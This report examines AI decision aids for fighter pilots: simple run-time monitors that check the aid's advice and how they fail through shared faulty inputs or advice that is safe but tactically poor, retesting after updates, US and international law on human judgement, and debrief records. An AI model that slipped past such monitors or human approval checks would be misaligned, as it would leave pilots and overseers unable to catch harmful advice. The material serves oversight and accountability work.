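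Testing alone can't establish that a complex program almost never gives dangerous advice. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in 100,000 hours, engineers would need about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, and they would have to start again each time they changed the program.

Run-time assurance adds a monitor, a much simpler program that checks each of the complex program's outputs as it runs. The pilot sees a recommendation only if it passes; otherwise the monitor blocks it or substitutes a backup that engineers have already verified. Only the monitor and the backup then need the most rigorous proof. They can be short enough for engineers to analyse line by line, which isn't possible for a neural network with millions of learned numbers.

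For a decision aid, the monitor might recompute whether a recommended dive leaves enough height for a pilot who reacts two seconds late, and whether the turn stays within the aircraft's limits. It could also check that enough fuel remains to get home. The Guardrails system described earlier applies the same idea to the flight controls. A monitor for advice can also choose to show nothing, which isn't an option when the software is flying the aircraft and must always keep it under control. But showing nothing leaves the pilot without help when a missile is coming, so the backup might be a standard escape turn, with a notice that the normal advice is unavailable.

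The monitor cannot detect a suggestion that is safe but tactically poor. For example, the aid might recommend a gentle level turn that gives the opponent an easy position to attack from. The monitor would accept the turn because it is within every limit, leaves plenty of height and uses little fuel. To reject it, the monitor would have to predict the opponent's reply and compare the turn with better ones. It would then be a second decision aid, about as complex as the first and just as hard to verify.

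In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recommendations, one would fly the aircraft into the ground and 50 others are poor. A monitor that catches 99% of recommendations that would fly the aircraft into the ground cuts their rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a large gain in safety. But the pilot still receives all 50 poor recommendations, some of which could be fatal in a fight.

The monitor can also fail if its inputs are wrong. If it takes the aircraft's weight from the same faulty fuel gauge as the recommender, both will miscalculate the turn in the same way. If it relies on the same tracks, it will approve a course that passes close to a hostile aircraft labelled as friendly. A separate data source, such as a second height sensor, helps with some of these errors, but a fighter seldom has a separate source of data on the enemy.

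### Testing again after every update

Test results apply only to the version of the software that produced them. The Department of War's statement that one adjustment "would have" raised validity from 70% to more than 90% is a forecast. To confirm it, the developers would have to run the adjusted software and check that the change had not made previously valid recommendations invalid.

An average score can hide the situations in which an update made the advice worse. Suppose the old version of an aid gives good advice in 900 of 1,000 test scenarios and the new version in 930. The new version may have fixed 70 scenarios and broken 40. Pilots who had learned to trust the aid in those 40 situations would now get worse advice and have no reason to expect it. So engineers need to run both versions on the same scenarios and examine each one where the result changed. Comparing the versions on separate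 random scenarios would be far less efficient, because detecting a drop from 90% to 88% would take about 3,800 scenarios for each version.

If developers rerun the same scenarios and repeatedly keep whichever version scores highest, the software gradually fits those scenarios, and its score rises faster than its performance elsewhere. An air force can guard against this by keeping some scenarios hidden from the developers and by adding new ones when opponents change their tactics.

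A small update can affect much more than the part it changes. New data on one enemy missile moves the boundary on the pilot's map, which changes the scores of manoeuvres near that boundary and the estimated chance of losing the fight. The engineers would then have to repeat the calibration check, even if the program that produces the estimate had not changed. Rewording a warning does not affect those calculations, but it could change how quickly pilots respond, which the engineers could find out only by testing it with pilots.

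Exchangeable modules have to be tested together as well as alone, because a tool that performs well with one company's list of targets may do badly with another's. In MASH, each simulation combined tools from different companies for the three tasks, and Ohlund wants the Air Force to be able to replace any of them when a better one appears. If seven teams each supplied a tool for every task, there would be 343 combinations to test.

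The time needed for testing limits how quickly an air force can safely use new software. Project Overwatch retrained its classifier within minutes between flights, but running 10,000 simulated three-minute fights in real time on 500 processors would take an hour, and trials with pilots would take days. If an update were urgent, for example to recognise a radar that had just appeared, an air force could install it after the automated tests alone and tell pilots which labels are new. Skipping the pilot trials would be harder to justify for a program that had learned new manoeuvres, because the pilots using it would be the first people to discover what had changed.

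## What human oversight do law and policy require?

Most rules on autonomy in weapons concern machines that select and attack targets themselves. A tactical decision aid leaves both steps to the pilot, so those rules may not cover it, even when the pilot has only seconds to reject its advice. If an aid labels an aircraft hostile and shows a firing cue, and the pilot fires two seconds later, the law treats the attack as the pilot's decision, even though the pilot probably had too little time to find out whether the label was wrong.

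Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses raised this problem before a US congressional human rights commission in September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers armed aircraft with a pilot on board as well as drones, and it classifies weapon systems by whether an operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific target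 groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft such as the MiG-29.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous system explicitly includes software that identifies potential targets, cues them to the operator, prioritises selected targets or times the shot, provided the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. A target suggestion or firing cue therefore falls within the directive when it is part of a weapon system. Under this wording, software could release the missile itself and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as the pilot had selected the target.

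| What the software does | Likely position under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Suggests a target, which the pilot accepts or rejects | Semi-autonomous |
| Shows when to fire at a target the pilot has selected | Semi-autonomous |
| Selects a target and fires unless the pilot stops it | Autonomous, with operator supervision |
| Suggests a turn to escape a missile | Not on the list of functions, so covered at most as part of the armed aircraft |
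| Answers questions about tactics on a separate tablet | Probably outside, as it is not a weapon system |

Most autonomous systems need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service, but semi-autonomous systems do not. Supervised systems that defend a crewed aircraft against a sudden attack are also exempt if they engage objects rather than people. This exemption could cover software that automatically shoots at an incoming missile.

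A semi-autonomous system must still pass a legal review and realistic tests against opponents who adapt. The Department of Defense also requires a display that trained operators can readily understand and that clearly shows which actions belong to the operator and which to the system. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision, and it does not require the display to show an alternative or the software's uncertainty.

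The directive's safety standard also gives the pilot limited protection. It defines minimising failures as reducing "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A wrong firing cue can cause an unintended engagement, but a wrong turn that gets the pilot shot down does not count as one, because the pilot's side has not attacked anyone by mistake. The general requirements for testing and training still apply to the aircraft, but the standard was not written to address bad defensive advice.

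### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that weapon systems be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Neither the directive nor any international agreement defines the phrase. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the US Mission to the United Nations defended this vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level of judgement changes with the circumstances.

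The directive's vagueness is defensible for a fighter, because a rule that gave pilots at least ten seconds to consider all advice would forbid a useful warning about a missile five seconds away. But the vagueness also makes it hard to show that a system falls short. If a test found that pilots accepted 98% of firing cues within two seconds, officials could disagree about whether that was too little judgement or appropriate for a fast engagement. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

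US policy does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each action, although many people assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 directive neither required one nor banned autonomous weapons. The 2023 version kept that approach. In 2026, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This goes further than the directive, but the Pentagon can abandon a statement to the press more easily than a written policy.

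### Revisions in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, aims to speed up the military's use of AI while keeping it reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Software that acts unless the pilot vetoes it could meet that definition, even though nobody approves its actions beforehand.

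A week later, the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risk that a rapid update would shorten testing or limit human judgement. His office says he also asked about friendly fire. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to its policy.

Just Security recommends that the update address AI that proposes courses of action to commanders, because it is unclear how definitions based on the weapon apply to such software. For example, a ground-based battle-management program could assign fighters to opponents without being part of any aircraft or missile.

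Doctrine, which guides how forces fight, is also changing. The US Air Force doctrine on AI quoted earlier, published in April 2025, warns that AI lacks context sensitivity. That is a good reason to let pilots overrule an aid, but the doctrine sets no test for whether they can do so in practice. A year later, the US military approved new targeting doctrine without releasing it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV reports that the doctrine describes humans as initiating actions today but envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". With such systems, a pilot would have to stop an unwanted action in time, rather than choose whether to accept a recommendation. The same document warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

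Britain's published policy comes closer to requiring human involvement. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase as flexible as the American one. The ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI applies to AI throughout British defence, including aids that leave the decision to the pilot.

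A policy also needs people to carry it out. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them meant to improve tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in service. Some projects were in early stages, and ten are too few to represent the rest. But the Pentagon office that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

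### Distinction and precautions in the air

The law of armed conflict applies whatever the software is called. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects. The rules on precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out these rules in the most detail. Britain and Sweden are parties to it, and the United States is not, but it accepts distinction as binding.

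The Protocol's rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land, but for operations in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Harvard's manual on air and missile warfare (2009), an expert restatement of the law that does not bind states, is more specific. It calls for feasible steps to verify that an aircraft is a military objective before attacking it, taking into account how immediate the threat is.

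An aid can change what is feasible. Suppose a second sensor could tell an airliner from a bomber in four seconds. A pilot with 58 seconds, as in the earlier missile example, has time to wait for it, but a pilot who must fire within three seconds does not. A pilot who sees the word "hostile" but not the weak evidence behind it may skip a check they had time to make. The law sets no percentage at which a label is good enough, so commanders must translate "feasible" into rules of engagement and display settings.

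These rules apply much less to a suggested turn. A turn to escape a missile is not an attack, so the pilot has no target to verify. The pilot would still have to take reasonable care if the turn could endanger civilians, for example by crossing an airliner's path. But the law mostly leaves the quality of defensive manoeuvres to the armed forces.

### Does an aid need a weapon review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Sweden and the United States set up such reviews in 1974, before the Protocol existed. Lawyers disagree about whether these reviews must cover software that only advises.

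On the narrow view, a decision aid needs no weapon review because the missile causes the injury and has had its own review. Armies do not review binoculars or maps as weapons, although both help people choose targets. If every program that informs a decision needed review, weather forecasting software would too, and reviewers would have less time for the systems most likely to cause unlawful harm.

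Supporters of a broader view, such as the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, argue that a decision-support system can be a means or method of warfare because it shapes how forces use their weapons. A missile that is lawful when pilots identify targets carefully may hit airliners if pilots rely on a classifier with many false alarms, and a review of the missile alone would not reveal this risk. Unlike binoculars, which leave identification to the user, a classifier also supplies an identification.

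The broader view is more persuasive for a target label or firing cue than for a suggested turn, because only the first two affect whom the pilot attacks. US policy partly supports this view. The Department of Defense requires a legal review when the armed forces acquire or modify a semi-autonomous weapon system, so adding a firing cue to a fighter should require a review. Software on a separate tablet might not need one, even if it gave the same advice.

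How extensively a system is reviewed can depend on whether it counts as a weapon. In September 2026, the US defence secretary signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that reviewers should finish weapon reviews within ten days, while systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. The memo does not cover fighters, but a similar rule for aircraft would raise the question of whether software that uses a passive sensor's signals to label a contact as hostile is still just part of the sensor.

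Software updates also make legal review difficult. Lockheed Martin retrained its Overwatch classifier within minutes, and even a ten-day review would be far too slow to repeat before each flight. Lawyers could instead approve an update process with fixed limits, such as a maximum rate of false hostile labels on a hidden test set. Updates within those limits could go ahead without a new review, unless they added a new kind of target or made the software start recommending attacks.

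### New rules or existing law

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the Geneva Conventions, recommended new binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2021. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict where, for how long and against what the others can operate. The proposal does not cover pilot decision-support software, because the ICRC defines autonomous weapons as ones that select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC also says that AI used to support military decisions should assist human judgement without replacing it, and that people must make the legal assessments themselves.

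The United States and Russia are among the states that have resisted a new treaty on autonomous weapons, arguing that existing law is sufficient. This argument has some force for decision aids, because a person still decides on each attack and must take precautions with or without software. A treaty might also lock in definitions that soon go out of date.

Existing law judges pilots largely by the information they had at the time, and decision-support software supplies much of that information. If the software wrongly labels an airliner as hostile and the pilot reasonably believes it, the pilot may kill the passengers without breaking the law. States can address this under existing law only if they apply it earlier, when they set error limits, decide what the screen shows and train pilots. A treaty limited to weapons that select their own targets would not solve this problem.

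The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI into three levels: assistance to a person, teamwork between a person and AI, and advanced automation. An aid that suggests a turn would fall in the first level. These levels are guidance for civil aviation and do not bind air forces, though designers could use them. The Stanford checklist assistant would come under civil rules if a company sold it for European business jets, but not if an air force used it only in fighters.

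### What makes approval real

According to Military Times, Mysyshyn told the hearing that the person making the final decision may lack the time, the information or the ability to challenge a recommendation. For a pilot, we can test this by asking whether they have enough time to consider the advice, information that does not come from the software, an alternative to compare with the advice, and the authority to refuse it.

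Operators need adequate information and training, as well as time, to oversee a weapon system. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and could have refused to fire, but they had little reason to do so because they received no transponder reply from the Tornado, had no direct link to the wider air picture, and had trained more to react to threats than to recognise false alarms.

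| Test | Suggested turn away from a missile | Cue to fire at a distant aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Often a few seconds | Often tens of seconds, unless the opponent can already fire |
| Independent information | View outside, missile warning receiver, wingman's call | Another kind of sensor, a controller, known airline routes |
| Alternative | Next-best escape direction | Wait, seek better identification or leave |
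| Authority to refuse | The pilot flies another way | The pilot holds fire, and commanders accept that choice |

A suggested turn will often fail the first test in a dogfight. The pilot can partly make up for this by exercising judgement before take-off. In a simulator, the pilot could try the escapes the aid may recommend, rule out some and decide to follow the rest unless there is a clear reason not to. The pilot can also correct a turn after starting it, and whoever accepts the advice is the main person at risk from a mistake.

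Approval in advance works less well for firing a weapon than for a manoeuvre. A commander can decide before the flight that a certain kind of evidence is enough to identify an enemy, but not whether a particular contact is an airliner. A missile is also hard to call back. A cue to fire therefore needs more checking than a cue to turn, and there is usually more time to check it.

Suppose ten of 100 firing cues point at the wrong aircraft and an independent check would catch eight of them. If the pilot always has time for the check, two wrong shots remain. If only half the cues leave enough time, about six remain. Giving the cue earlier, while still warning that the identification is incomplete, could prevent some of these wrong shots without a better classifier.

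The software can also narrow the pilot's options before it shows the cue to fire. Helsing's Centaur flew the aircraft and cued the pilot when to fire, so it had already chosen the aircraft's position by the time a cue appeared. Holding fire may then leave the pilot close to an armed opponent. To have a real choice, the pilot needs a say in the approach, or at least a way to disengage until the shot.

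Pilots' authority to refuse a cue depends on how the air force reviews their decisions after landing. If a pilot rejects a correct cue and the target escapes, superiors may want an explanation, whereas a pilot who follows a wrong cue can blame the software. This gives pilots a reason to accept advice they doubt, unless the air force examines accepted and rejected cues equally closely and judges both decisions by what the pilot could have known at the time.

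### The pilot, the commander and the developer

Under the Department of Defense's ethical principles, its personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. Under international law, the state is also responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces, even if no court convicts anyone. Dividing responsibility among individuals is harder.

War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A pilot who shot down an airliner would therefore probably not be guilty of one if they honestly and reasonably believed a decision aid that had labelled it hostile. The pilot would have a weaker defence if they had heard the airliner's crew on the radio and fired anyway.

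Command responsibility makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known about subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It may not apply here either, because software is not a subordinate and a pilot's honest mistake is not a crime. Just Security raises the related case of drones that pursue a tank formation after it has split up. It is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for a later unlawful attack.

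Commanders, however, have their own duties. If a commander knew that the aid mislabelled airliners near a busy route and still ordered pilots to rely on it there, the commander would have failed in planning the attack. A commander's responsibility is easier to establish than a pilot's, because commanders have time to read test results and can restrict where pilots use the aid.

Developers are further from the decision but may be the only people who knew about a fault. In the United States, they have some protection from lawsuits. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash, the Supreme Court held that a contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government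 did not. The last condition gives companies a reason to report known errors, though not necessarily to look for unknown ones.

The Pentagon has set clearer duties for software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026, developers have been fully accountable for code they generate with AI, and that people must review AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. These rules cover only development, so they do not settle who is responsible when correctly written software gives bad tactical advice.

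### Records for the debriefing

A debriefing needs a recording because pilots can misremember what an aid displayed. A useful one would include each recommendation, when it appeared, the inputs and software version that produced it, the other options and their scores, and what the pilot did next. It should also include manoeuvres that the feasibility filter removed, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the best escape was ever on the list.

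Recording the manoeuvres the software considers takes little storage. If it scores 28 candidates once a second and saves 20 four-byte numbers for each, it produces about 8 megabytes an hour. Raw sensor data takes far more, but without it investigators may be unable to tell whether a wrong label came from the sensor or the classifier. A compromise is to save the raw data for the minute before and after each firing cue or missile warning.

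Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that complex AI can make it difficult to reconstruct a recommendation afterwards. Investigators can at least run the same software version on the recorded inputs to see whether it gives the same advice, then change one input at a time. If removing a doubtful radar signal changes "hostile" to "unknown", the label depended on that signal. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's new software rules require teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. A similar record for the decision-support software itself would let investigators find the exact version that flew.

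The records also create risks. An enemy who recovered them from a wreck could learn which signals the aircraft recognises, so the records need encryption. Pilots might also switch off an aid if they expected every recommendation they rejected to count against them. Air forces could use routine recordings for training and open them to disciplinary investigators only after a serious incident.

Oversight also requires someone to study the records. According to Military Times, a Pentagon inspector general's review in May 2026 found that funding had ended for a platform for managing data on civilian harm, and that a senior committee on the subject had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the hearing that the US military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful attacks on civilians.
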